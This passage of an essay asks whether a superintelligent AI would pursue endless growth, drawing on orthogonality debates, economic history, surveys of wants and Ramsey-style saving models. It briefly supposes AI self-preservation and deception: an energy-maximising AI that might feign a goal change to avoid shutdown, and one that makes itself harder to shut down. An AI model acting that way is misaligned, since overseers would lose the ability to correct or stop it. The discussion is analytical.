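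That premise is hard to accept once someone states it. A reader of Jezos's notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body will nourish younger organisms. Urging people to assist a law of nature is also odd. As *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* observes, someone thrown from an aeroplane can't choose whether to fall. If people can choose whether to accelerate growth, the tendency isn't strong enough to compel them.

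An AI could understand all of this physics and treat it as a fact to plan around, the way engineers treat rust. Similarly, many people know that sexual desire evolved because it spread their ancestors' genes, and they still use contraception without thinking it a mistake.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* also warns that changing environments eliminate systems that stop adapting. This would give an AI that wanted to survive a reason to adapt, but adapting doesn't always mean growing. Elephants that reached some Mediterranean islands, for example, evolved into dwarfs. The physics doesn't favour a particular economic system either, since planned economies also burn coal. O'Neill and colleagues find the movement's faith in markets more worrying than its faith in technology, and England's equation doesn't support that faith in markets.

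Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, treats wanting as a thermodynamic process, but this gives effective accelerationists little support for the claim that physics directly supplies a motive for growth. Kiefer argues that only living agents harness entropy to generate their own actions, that this is essential to desire and value, and that simulated agents have no true motivation. If that's right, an AI running on ordinary computers wouldn't inherit a cosmic desire for growth. It might still expand, because a program can acquire resources whether or not it wants anything in Kiefer's sense.

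### Whether a reflective machine would drop a pointless goal

The case that intelligence would reject growth starts from the fact that people sometimes change their minds about what to live for. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. When forecasters say that AI will surpass us and escape our control, they mean general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. When they rely on the orthogonality thesis, they mean only instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal.

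Müller and Cannon think a general intelligence could reflect on its goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether that was worth doing and stop. If a superintelligence can do whatever humans can do and more, it should be able to ask the same question. Someone who disagrees would have to hold that it couldn't reflect, wouldn't bother to, would never revise its goals, or wouldn't act on the revised goals. Humans sometimes reflect, revise and act, so Müller and Cannon want a substantial argument for any of these claims.

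Müller and Cannon doubt that forecasters can justify predicting a machine beyond human control if they mean instrumental intelligence throughout their argument. AlphaZero is superhuman at chess and Go but has no information about anything outside the game, and they ask how such a system could ever come to act beyond it. They still think instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

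They are right that it is inconsistent to describe a superintelligence as a mind like ours, only better, and then assume without argument that it would never question its goal. So we can't take it for granted that an AI built to pursue growth would continue to want it.

But a system that can revise its goals won't necessarily tend to revise them in a particular direction. Müller and Cannon say that people often reflect when one goal conflicts with another, but a machine whose only goal involved sand, like Chiang's strawberry AI, would have no second goal to conflict with it. The AlphaZero example also gives less support than it seems to, because a system could move beyond a board game and plan across finance, law and engineering without questioning its aim, which is the kind of reflection Müller and Cannon have in mind.

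*Artificial Will* describes "neorationalists", philosophers who hold that a truly intelligent being must be able to reshape its own goals and norms without end. They reject Land's idea that all intelligent beings share basic drives. But such a being might not permanently settle for having enough, because it could give up growth and later revise its goals to pursue it again.

### What a discovered morality might recommend

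Some people expect a superintelligence to discover moral truths and revise its goals to match them. They compare ethics with mathematics, arguing that if there are facts about what is right, a mind much better than ours should find more of them. On this view, an AI that found endless growth to be wrong would stop pursuing it.

This argument works only if moral truths exist, a machine can find them by thinking, and finding them changes what the machine does. Motivational internalism is the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily bring some motivation. Its opponents think that someone could judge an act wrong and feel no pull against it. Even if internalism is true, the motivation might be weak, and most people have at some point done what they thought was wrong. A machine could also become very good at predicting what humans call wrong without making any moral judgements of its own,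 much as an atheist can become an expert on canon law.

The argument also assumes that the moral truths would condemn endless growth, which is far from obvious. Classical utilitarians rank outcomes by total happiness minus suffering. If they are right, and happy artificial minds are possible, an AI that knew this might conclude that it should fill every reachable star system with such minds. If agents must instead respect people's rights or leave wild places alone, the AI would stop much sooner. So even if a superintelligence would find the right answer, we can't use that to predict restraint unless we already have some idea of what the answer is.

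### Civilisations that might have given up growth

Some researchers have suggested that advanced civilisations stop growing, and that this explains why we haven't seen any. The galaxy is old enough for an expanding species to have crossed it many times, yet there is no sign of one, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum (2009) question the assumption that civilisations can grow exponentially for long enough to fill a galaxy. They point to the difficulty of sustaining growth on Earth, and propose that other civilisations may have grown slowly, or grown quickly and collapsed.

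Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic Burnout and Homeostatic Awakening*, give intelligence a larger role in the choice to limit growth. They start from studies of cities, which find that productivity and total energy use rise more than in proportion to population. Growth that feeds on itself in this way can speed up until, mathematically, it becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, a population that initially grows by 2% a year, with a growth rate that rises with the 0.15 power of its size, would become infinite after $1/(0.15 \times 0.02)$ years, or about 333. A real society has to avoid this by innovating, which resets the process, but each reset has to come sooner than the last. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a planet-wide civilisation would eventually be unable to innovate fast enough and would collapse, unless it had understood its own course in time and chosen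 stability and wellbeing over growth. They call this choice a "homeostatic awakening".

Nobody has observed another civilisation doing either of these things. Both proposals extend patterns from human history to beings we know nothing about, and both suggest that giving up growth could explain why we see no signs of them. Other explanations also fit, such as intelligent life being very rare, or Hanson's suggestion that humans appeared early.

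The proposals also challenge orthogonality less than they might seem to. In the collapse scenarios, growth ends because the civilisation can't continue, even if its goals stay the same. A civilisation that awakens does use its intelligence to change course, but because it wants to survive and live well. An AI with the same concerns might make the same choice if growth really was going to end badly. One that cared only about capturing as much energy as possible might prefer a brief, enormous expansion to a long, modest existence.

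### How the orthogonality thesis holds up

Defenders of orthogonality can answer both Land and his opponents that understanding a fact about a goal doesn't by itself give an agent a motive to change the goal. Suppose an AI values only the energy it collects, and expects to collect 1,000 units over its lifetime. It could rewrite itself to want just enough to run a hospital, and would then collect 50. Even if it knows that its current goal is an accident of training, that humans think the goal is foolish and that it would be content after the change, it compares the two futures using its current goal, which ranks 1,000 above 50. For the same reason, an AI that already wanted only to run the hospital could read Land, agree that expanding machines will probably inherit the galaxy, and still collect only its 50 units.

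Even in this picture, the energy collector, like Omohundro's criminal systems, might accept a new goal to avoid being shut down. It might also pretend to change.

Müller and Cannon could object that the example assumes what it is supposed to prove, because an agent that judges everything by a fixed goal is instrumentally intelligent by definition. They point out that in standard mathematical models, an ideal agent cannot revise what counts as a reward. Such models show that we can coherently describe a brilliant agent with a fixed and arbitrary goal, but not that the systems engineers build will be like that.

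*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk exaggerate the danger by treating the orthogonality thesis, a claim about what is possible, as a claim about what is likely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses the thesis more modestly, as one reason not to expect intelligence alone to make an AI friendly.

In simple machines, ability and goals can vary separately. Chess programs of very different strengths all play to win, and a programmer can make one play to lose by reversing the sign of its scores, without making it any worse at searching. Learned systems are harder to judge, because they may acquire their concepts and goals together. Suppose a medieval AI had the goal of balancing its patients' humours, the four fluids that doctors once thought governed health. Once it learned that the theory was false, it would have to decide whether it now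 cared about health, the fluids or nothing in particular. Learning more would have changed its goal, or at least forced it to reinterpret that goal. This is a serious problem for the view that goals stay fixed while beliefs improve. But the change has no obvious direction, so it gives us no reason to expect that a more intelligent AI would embrace growth or reject it.

A fairer test would train weaker and stronger models to pursue the same odd goal, then give each of them time to reflect and a real opportunity to abandon it, with no reward for either choice. If stronger models dropped many different goals and settled on similar new ones, that would support the idea that intelligence determines goals. Researchers would still have to rule out that the models had all learned those goals from the same human writing.

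Land is right only if any agent that understood its situation well enough would have a reason to expand its intelligence, whatever it wanted before, and would be moved by that reason. The fact that expanding agents tend to win is not enough, because an agent that doesn't care about winning can accept the fact and ignore it. The opposite view requires reasons against endless growth that apply to every agent regardless of its goals. A superintelligence would have to be able to recognise these reasons and be moved by them strongly enough to override whatever it was built to do. Korsgaard and other philosophers have defended parts of this, but the claim about motivation is difficult to establish even for humans.

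Developers could try to give an AI the goal of doing whatever is right, even where they are mistaken about what that is. A discovery about ethics would then change the AI's behaviour, because its developers had made it care about ethics. Such an AI might give up growth after hearing a good argument against it, or start building space probes after hearing a good utilitarian argument for expansion.

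## The evidence on whether humans want endless growth

Introductory economics textbooks often present unlimited wants as a fact about humans. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the psychologist Paul Bain quotes a textbook in which the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and colleagues write that scarcity exists because "people have unlimited wants in a world of limited resources". If the textbooks are right, Chiang's charge that forecasters project capitalism onto machines is much weaker, because the value they project would be a human one.

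Growth-seeking could instead be something particular cultures learned. Or it could come from institutions that punish people who don't pursue growth, whether or not they want it. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they make different predictions. If growth-seeking is part of human nature, it should appear in every period and place. If it is cultural, it should vary between them. If institutions cause it, people should keep pursuing growth even when they say they have enough.

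### Incomes before and after 1820

The OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy* summarises the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of incomes from long before governments measured them. In his estimates, average income per person didn't rise at all during the first millennium, and rose by only about 50% between 1000 and 1820. That is roughly 0.05% a year, a rate at which income takes 1,400 years to double. *The Maddison Project* (2024), from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, reports that income per person rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020. That is a nearly fourteenfold increase, or about 1.3% a year.

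Over a life of sixty years, the earlier rate raises income by 3%, while the later rate more than doubles it. Nobody would notice a 3% rise amid the swings between good and bad harvests, so for most of history people had no reason to expect their grandchildren to be richer than they were.

These figures are reconstructions, and Our World in Data warns that no official statistics exist for the period before 1900. Some places also had spells of growth before 1820. Total output grew more than income per person. The world's population rose fourfold between 1000 and 1820, so output must have risen about sixfold, but most of the increase went to feeding more people.

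Human nature can't have changed much around 1820, so it can't explain by itself why growth took off then. But medieval peasants may have wanted far more than they had and lacked any way to get it, so slow growth doesn't show that they were content. The income figures reflect both what people wanted and what they were able to do, so they can't be used to measure either one separately.

### When governments began to aim for growth

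Government targets are better evidence of intentions, and growth became a target surprisingly late. In *Undoing the Ideology of Growth*, the historian Matthias Schmelzer (2016) writes that growth became a key policy goal throughout the world in the late 1940s and early 1950s. During the Great Depression, governments had begun to manage "the economy" as a single, measurable thing, but they aimed for stability and employment. The Second World War, the rebuilding of Europe and the Cold War then turned their attention to expansion.

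Schmelzer used the archives of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and of its predecessor to identify four assumptions that made growth seem a natural goal. Officials assumed that GDP measures economic activity adequately, that growth solves many different social problems, that it has essentially no limit under the right policies, and that it is practically the same as progress or a necessary means to it. Growth was also politically convenient because it let governments promise everyone more and avoid arguing about who should have less.

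In 1961 the United States proposed that OECD members adopt a joint growth target for the decade. According to EconoSpeak's *The Great Growth Target Leak of 1961* (2016), a blog post that quotes at length from Schmelzer's book, the British, Canadian and Belgian delegations were sceptical, and so was the OECD's secretary-general. Even some US Treasury officials doubted that output was a good measure of progress. Then someone leaked the plan to the press just before ministers met. Newspapers treated it as a reply to Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about future Soviet output. The American delegation denied this. The German economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, complained that ministers were reading in the papers what they were supposed to decide that day.

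The ministers still adopted a target of 50% growth over ten years, or about 4.1% a year. A writer for the Christian Science Monitor had argued that the United States had already won its race and should work on housing, schools and poverty instead. The officials assumed that any country, however rich, could keep growing by 4% or 5% a year with the right policies. According to EconoSpeak, nobody in these discussions distinguished between adding the same amount each year and adding the same percentage.

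For the Americans, then, growth was at least partly a way to outdo the Soviet Union. In *The Growth Paradigm in the Spotlight*, Schmelzer (2016) calls growth a means to other ends, useful in one period and possibly an obstacle in another. His history is strong evidence against states naturally aiming for endless GDP growth, but weaker evidence about what people want. Kings wanted gold and land long before anyone calculated GDP, and Schmelzer traces secular ideas of economic progress back to the eighteenth century. The Cold War also gave governments a rival to keep up with, so they might have pursued growth even without an ideology that praised it.

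### The mower who took the afternoon off

It is easier to tell whether people want more when someone offers it to them. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), the German sociologist Max Weber described landowners who raised piece rates at harvest time to get the crop in faster, but found that some workers did less. In his example, a man paid 1 mark an acre mows 2.5 acres a day and earns 2.5 marks. When his employer raises the rate to 1.25 marks, he could earn 3.75 marks by mowing 3 acres, but he mows 2 acres and earns the same 2.5 marks as before.

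Weber thought that people don't naturally want to earn more and more. They want to earn enough to live as they are used to living. He therefore tried to explain why some people treat making money as a duty that is never finished, and his explanation was religious. Calvinists and other strict Protestants valued hard work in a calling and disapproved of spending the proceeds on pleasure, which left them with little to do with their profits except reinvest them. In the terms of this debate, accumulating wealth became something close to a final goal for them.

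An economist can explain the mower's choice without mentioning tradition. A higher rate means he gives up more pay for each hour of rest, but it also makes him richer, and richer people can afford more rest. If the second effect is larger, he works less. On this account his wants may have no limit, and he would probably have accepted the 3.75 marks if he could have had them for the same work.

The example therefore shows that some people won't give up an afternoon for more money, though they may still want the money. But endless expansion would require them to give things up. Weber's figures are an illustration, not a survey, so we can't use them to estimate how many workers behaved this way.

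### Foragers and the Zen road

In *The Original Affluent Society*, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that a society is affluent when people can easily satisfy their material wants, which they can do "either by producing much or desiring little". In his account, industrial societies take the first route, while hunter-gatherers take what he calls the Zen road, wanting few and finite things that simple tools are enough to provide.

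Sahlins considers scarcity a relation between what people want and their means of getting it. A bow and arrow is adequate for someone who wants to stay healthy, but not for someone who wants a car. He argues that market societies create scarcity by putting a huge range of goods within reach and making every purchase mean going without something else. In his view, anthropologists who pitied hunters had imagined them having modern desires and only Stone Age tools to satisfy them.

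His main evidence was about working time. From studies in Arnhem Land in northern Australia and among the Dobe !Kung of the Kalahari, he concluded that hunter-gatherers spent an average of three to five hours a day on food. He reasoned that if people have spare time and don't use it to produce more, they must have enough.

The studies can't support so strong a conclusion. David Kaplan, in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, describes how researchers collected the Australian data. One group consisted of nine adults, with no children to feed, whom the researchers had picked up at a mission station and persuaded to live off the land for eleven days. By the fifth day they were so tired of the food that several of the men threatened to leave the study and walked to the settlement of Oenpelli to buy flour and rice, though they apparently agreed not to eat it and to carry on. Two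 other groups took part for only four days each. Sahlins acknowledged some of these problems but still concluded that the people didn't work hard.

The !Kung figures came from the anthropologist Richard Lee, who recorded one camp for four weeks in July 1964 and found that adults spent about 20 hours a week getting food. Lee's study ended just before the driest months, when food is scarce and people have to work harder for it or eat worse. The 20 hours also left out work done in camp. When Lee later added toolmaking and housework, including cooking, the total came to about 44 hours a week for men and 40 for women. A later reanalysis of data from the 1960s, *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"*, found that the group's nutrition and health were precarious at best. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* notes that Sahlins had little data and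 that work is hard to measure.

Kaplan also asks whether Sahlins had any direct evidence of what these people wanted. Spare time alone doesn't show that people have all they want, because they may stop working when more work would be useless. The Mundurucu of Brazil, for example, had plenty of leisure but went hungry when heavy rain made hunting impossible. The Australians who wanted flour and rice had an unmet want, though a modest one.

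A passage that Sahlins quotes about the !Kung may be more informative than the hours. The ethnographer says they had all the everyday objects they needed, because they made them from materials that were free to anyone. But she adds that as they meet more Europeans they "will need and want more", and that they already feel inferior when they are unclothed among people who are dressed. This suggests that human wants grow with what people see others have, rather than being fixed at a low level or naturally unlimited. A society's wants can therefore stay modest for a very long time and then rise quickly.

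### Beliefs that keep invention going

A society full of people who want more will still stop growing if it runs out of ways to produce more. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining what sustained growth requires. According to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, he distinguishes knowing how to make something work ("prescriptive" knowledge) from knowing why it works ("propositional" knowledge).

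Joel Mokyr concludes that innovations follow one another in a self-generating process only when people have scientific explanations for why they work (Nobel Prize Outreach, 2025, *Joel Mokyr*). In 1796, for example, Edward Jenner showed that infecting people with cowpox protected them against smallpox, but nobody could explain why, and for decades smallpox was the only disease the method was used against. Once Louis Pasteur and others understood that microbes cause disease, they could look for vaccines against many more. A society must also be open to new ideas and willing to allow change.

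In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr traced this openness to a change in beliefs among educated Europeans between about 1500 and 1700. They came to think that people could understand nature and should use that understanding to improve daily life, and that the ancients had no special authority. Scholars who wrote to one another across borders could spread an idea even if their own rulers disliked it.

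If Mokyr is right, growth since 1820 depends on a culture that began with Europeans who believed in useful knowledge, rather than on a culture of greed. Someone who wants to cure smallpox has a finite aim, and may contribute to that growth without wanting the economy to get bigger. We therefore can't infer from a growing economy that its members want endless growth, or from a stagnant one that they are content.

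### The price of an ideal life

Asking people directly avoids some of these difficulties. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) describes a study in which Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked about 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life", realistic or not, and then choose one of eight lotteries to enter. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

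The lotteries all had the same odds, so people didn't have to settle for a smaller prize to avoid the work, risk or lawbreaking that getting a very large sum usually takes. Anyone whose wants were unlimited should have chosen $100 billion.

Less than a quarter of respondents overall wanted unlimited wealth. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that the share ranged from 8% in China to 39% in Indonesia, with the United States at 32%. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022) reports that in 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would give them their ideal life. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less.

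The choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, fell to very few at $1 billion, and rose again at $100 billion. So the sample seems to contain a majority who want to be comfortably rich and a minority who want as much as they can get. The minority tended to be younger and to live in cities. They were more likely than others to say they would spend the money on social problems, though most of them still planned to spend it on themselves. They didn't value helping people any more than others did.

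The differences between countries don't fit a simple version of the idea that capitalism creates unlimited wants. Reynolds notes that the share of people choosing the top prize was similar in more and less developed countries, although richer countries encourage more consumption. The share was higher in countries where people accept inequality more readily and put the group before the individual, but China has both characteristics and had the lowest share of all.

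These answers are about imaginary money, so the choices had no real consequences. Some people may have avoided the top prize because they feared kidnappers and begging letters, not because they had no use for the money. Others may have picked it as a joke. People also chose alone, so a lottery question can't measure a wish to stay ahead of others. Someone who is happy with $10 million might feel differently if all their neighbours had won $1 billion.

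Even "limited" wants can be very large. Giving $10 million to each of the world's eight billion people would take $80 quadrillion, about 800 times the world's yearly GDP. A family with $100,000 that gets 2% richer every year would need about 233 years to reach $10 million. Wants of this size would eventually bring growth to an end, but it could continue for centuries first.

People might also raise their target as they approached it. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that wants rise as fast as incomes, so the gap between what people have and what they want never closes. He used an American survey from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that about a third had no unfulfilled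 wants on the list. People with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

This is a fair reply to Easterlin, whose conclusion rested on selected parts of the data. But the list had only ten goods, so a rich person who owned all ten would count as satisfied even if they wanted a yacht. Bain says he and Bongiorno addressed this by also checking whether people wanted "a lot of money" or a job that paid much more than average. Only about half wanted either one. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, which he links to cuts in public services under Ronald Reagan. The timing fits, but much else changed in those years. If he is right, some people want more money because they feel less secure, and would want less if they felt safer.

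Bain accuses economists of defending a dogma, but one journal editor who rejected the reanalysis told him that very few economists believe wants are literally unlimited. Economic theory can work with the weaker assumption that people currently want more than is available. Bain's results undermine the textbooks' claim about human nature but are compatible with this weaker assumption.

### When people can't afford to stop

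Weber thought that capitalism had outgrown its religious origins, and that the Puritans' descendants had to live for their work as the Puritans had chosen to. Researchers still disagree about how far that is true. VÖÖ's *Working group on growth imperatives*, a project of a German association for ecological economics, distinguishes authors who attribute the fixation on growth to mentality from those who suspect a structural compulsion.

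In *Growth imperatives*, Richters and Siemoneit (2019) try to determine which supposed compulsions to grow are real. They sort the proposed mechanisms by whom they affect (firms, households or states) and by how coercive they are. Someone who buys a bigger car to impress the neighbours faces social pressure but could stop, while someone who needs a car to get to work because the local employers have closed and the bus no longer runs has much less choice. They count a mechanism as a growth imperative only if it threatens serious loss.

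The mechanism they accept is technological innovation. An earlier version of the paper, *The contested concept of growth imperatives*, calls it a "systematic necessity" to make net investments, which go beyond replacing worn-out equipment. Suppose two bakeries sell loaves at €2 that cost €1.80 to make. One buys a better oven, which cuts its cost to €1.50, and lowers its price to €1.70. The other loses 10 cents on every loaf if it matches that price. Its owner may have been happy with the old oven and income, but must now invest or close.

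So far the town eats no more bread than before, and the economy needn't have grown. The pressure for overall growth comes from the bakers who lose their jobs. If productivity rises by 2% a year and output stays the same, then after ten years the economy needs 18% fewer hours of work. A government could respond by shortening everyone's working week, but it is usually easier to encourage growth and hope that new firms hire the workers who lost their jobs.

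Richters and Siemoneit reject another popular explanation, that interest forces economies to grow. According to this argument, banks create most money by lending it, and borrowers must pay back more than they received, so the economy has to keep growing to supply the difference. But if a bank lends €100 at 5% and then spends the €5 of interest on wages and dividends, borrowers can earn that money and use it for their next payment. Borrowers can therefore pay interest in an economy of constant size unless the bank or its owners keep hoarding what they receive, which is a decision about saving that interest itself doesn't require.

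This account explains how a population with mostly limited wants can have an economy that keeps growing. Here the threat of loss makes the contented baker act like an ambitious one, whereas the economic selection of firms changes who owns the capital even if no one changes their behaviour. The account also leaves more choice than the word "imperative" suggests. The baker is trapped, but a government that fears unemployment can share out work or income in other ways, even if voters make that difficult.

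### Whether evolution favoured accumulation

Some economists think natural selection made people more inclined to accumulate, and recently enough to help explain the Industrial Revolution. In *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (2002), Oded Galor and Omer Moav built a model in which parents differ in how much they value their children's skills relative to how many children they have. For most of history in the model, families that invest in skills earn more and can keep more children alive, so their preference spreads over many generations. A more skilled population improves technology faster, which makes skills more valuable, until growth accelerates sharply. After that the advantage reverses, because these families choose to have fewer children.

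In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Gregory Clark used English wills from around 1600 to show that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There weren't enough farms and businesses for all the children of the rich, so many of them moved down in society, and Clark thinks they took their parents' patience, thrift and diligence with them. He left open whether they inherited these traits through genes or upbringing. He took the fall in interest rates, from 10% or more in medieval England to 4% or 5% by the eighteenth century, as a sign that people had become more patient.

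Lenders also accept lower rates when they worry less about default or about a king seizing their property, so falling rates may not mean that people became more patient. The economist Samuel Bowles questioned whether parents pass on such traits strongly enough. If children keep 30% of whatever sets their parents apart from the average, great-great-grandchildren keep less than 1%. Clark later studied rare surnames and argued that families keep about 75% of their social status in each generation, which would leave 32% after four generations. But families also pass on money and connections, so this doesn't prove that they pass on thrift. Robert Allen, another economic historian, explains Britain's early start by its high wages and cheap coal, which made labour-saving machines profitable there whether or not the British were unusually patient.

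Galor and Moav's model shows that selection could have produced growth in this way, but theory alone can't establish that the preference spread at the right time.

Even if these accounts are correct, they don't show that all humans want endless growth, because both require people to have differed in the relevant traits and the mix to have changed over time. These traits also differ from a desire for endless growth. Patience determines how long someone will wait for a benefit, not how much they want in total. A patient person may save for retirement for forty years and then stop. Parents who pay for a good school want their child to do well, which is a large but limited ambition.

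### From people to machines

The evidence contradicts the premise that every intelligent being we know of wants endless growth, so that premise can't support a prediction that an AI will want it too. Most people in the surveys named a sum that would be enough, Weber's mower went home early, and governments managed without growth targets until the middle of the twentieth century. Bostrom's forecast doesn't depend on this premise, because he expects a superintelligence to find resources useful even if it lacks most of the human motives for acquiring things.

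The fact that people can have enough doesn't show that a machine will. People stop for reasons outside their work or wealth. The mower gets tired and likes his afternoons free, and a lottery winner can only consume so much. A machine that mowed fields would have no such reasons unless its designers gave it some or it picked them up in training. Those designers wouldn't be a random sample of people from the 33 countries, either. An AI company's founders could belong to the minority who would choose the $100 billion, and their wishes would count for more than the average person's.

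The findings about institutions don't depend on what anyone wants, so they apply more directly to machines. If an AI ran the second bakery and wanted only to supply its own street with bread, it would still have to buy the new oven or find another way to stay in business.

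## When a rational agent keeps growing and when it stops

An agent without competitors can choose how much to expand. In economists' standard theory of that choice, growth depends on what the agent wants and on its return on investment. The theory allows endless growth but doesn't require it.

### How much a nation should save

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Saving reduces enjoyment now but builds capital that makes later life better. He assumed that the nation lasts forever with a constant population, that no disaster destroys its savings, and that enjoyment counts equally whenever it happens.

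Ramsey thought accumulation had a natural end at "bliss", his term for the highest rate of enjoyment that economic means can provide. A nation might reach bliss because more capital no longer raised its income or gave it more leisure, or because its people already had all the enjoyment they could conceive of. It might also get ever closer to bliss without reaching it. Ramsey dismissed the possibility that enjoyment could rise without limit, which is reasonable for people but not for a machine that values every additional paperclip as much as the last.

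Ramsey's rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the gap between bliss and present enjoyment. He illustrates it with a family that has £500 a year. On his invented scale, spending £200 a year gives the family 3 units of enjoyment a year, and bliss is 8 units, which takes £5,000 a year. Under the rule, they should spend £200 and save £300. If they saved £1 less, they would reach every later stage 1/300 of a year late. Because they are 5 units a year short of bliss, that delay would lose them 5/300, or 1/60, of a unit. An extra pound of spending is also worth about 1/60 of a unit, so they can't gain by moving a pound between spending and saving.

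The family wants a finite amount and will eventually stop saving, but until then it saves 60% of its income and aims for ten times what it has. Ramsey admits that 60% is far more than anyone would normally suggest saving. An AI with a finite goal could likewise expand very quickly for a long time.

### The growth rule

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyment less than earlier enjoyment, but he also worked out what happens if people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives the modern version of his result, which in simplified notation is

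$$g = \frac{r - p}{s}$$

- $g$ is the yearly growth in consumption that the agent plans.
- $r$ is the return on investment.
- $p$ is the discount rate.
- $s$ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If $s$ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of one more unit, and if $s$ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter.

An agent that gives up one unit this year gets $1 + r$ units next year. It discounts them by $p$ because it has to wait, and by $s \times g$ because it will be richer by then and need them less. Its plan is best when these two discounts together exactly offset the return.

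With a return of 5%, a discount rate of 1% and $s = 2$, the agent plans to grow by 2% a year. If the return falls to 1%, it plans no growth. Below 1%, it plans to shrink, and Ramsey describes consumption falling towards bare subsistence. The agent's wants are the same in all three cases. An AI might therefore expand quickly while good opportunities are plentiful and stop once it has used them up, without deciding that growth was a mistake.

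A patient AI with high returns would choose fast growth. People discount the future partly because they age and die, but a machine that can copy itself may have little reason to prefer consuming this year to next. If its discount rate is 0.1%, its return is 20% and $s$ is 1, it plans for its consumption to grow by 19.9% a year, doubling in less than four years. Such growth requires heavy saving. In the encyclopedia's example, with a 5% return and $s = 1$, a discount rate of 3% means investing 40% of output, while a rate of 0.1% means investing 98%, which the encyclopedia calls "outlandish". It would be for people, who would have to live on the other 2%, but a machine may need very little to keep running.

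The risk of not surviving works like a discount rate. An AI that expects a 5% chance each year that someone will shut it down for good would discount future benefits by about 5% a year, so it has less reason to invest. If its investments returned 5% a year, it would plan no growth. It would also have a reason to make itself harder to shut down.

AI could also change the returns people get from investing. Trammell and Korinek describe a simple economy in which machines wear out after one year. Suppose its people value next year's bread at 96% of this year's. A machine that takes one unit of output to build then has to produce more than 1.04 units to be worth building. If better AI raises a machine's output from 0.9 to 1.5 units, people who had saved nothing start to invest, and the economy can keep growing if they reinvest more than two-thirds of its output. Trammell and Korinek also describe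 the opposite case, in which automation moves income from people who save to people who spend, and output falls.

The rule breaks down for an agent that values every unit equally, because $s$ is then zero. As long as the return exceeds its discount rate, this agent always does better by investing everything for another year. If it expects to last forever, it has no best time to start making paperclips, so the theory yields no sensible plan for the purest example of a growth-seeking agent.

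### What an agent will risk in order to grow

The shape of an agent's utility function also determines how much risk it will accept. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and can try to reach 1,000, but will be left with only 1 if it fails.

If the agent's utility is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of units, staying put is worth 0.99, success is worth 0.999 and failure is worth 0. It should try only if the chance of failure is below $1 - 0.99/0.999$, or about 0.9%. If its utility is the logarithm of $c$, failure is again worth 0, but staying put is worth two-thirds as much as success, so it should accept a chance of failure of up to about 33%.

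| How the agent values resources | Planned growth with a 5% return and a 1% discount rate | Highest risk it accepts to go from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | Always invests and never consumes | 90% |
| Logarithmic | 4% a year | 33% |
| $1 - 1/c$ | 2% a year | 0.9% |
| Fully satisfied with 100 units | None | 0% |

The agent with utility $1 - 1/c$ has bounded utility, because no amount of resources can raise its utility above 1, so it wouldn't accept more than a 1% risk even for infinite resources. But it plans to grow by 2% a year for as long as the return stays at 5%, because each safe increase raises its utility slightly. Only the agent that is fully satisfied with 100 units has a bliss point it can reach.

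The risk limits also depend on how bad failure is. If failure left the agent with 10 units instead of 1, the logarithmic agent would accept a 50% risk and the bounded one about 9%.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to people deciding whether to use AI. He imagines an AI that raises consumption per person by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

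In his model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% growth divided by a 1% risk is 10. The ratio is now about six in the United States, where policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have less use for extra consumption and more to lose by dying.

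With logarithmic utility, the ratio rises slowly. People should use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept an overall extinction risk of about one in three. With $s = 2$, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk. With $s = 3$, they should stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% risk. If the AI were twice as dangerous, people should stop when the ratio reaches five. Americans have already passed that point, so they shouldn't use the AI at all.

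Jones also considers a one-time risk of extinction in exchange for a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite. People with logarithmic utility should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Those with $s = 2$ should accept about 7%, and those with $s = 3$ only 2.6%, because their utility has an upper limit even if consumption is infinite.

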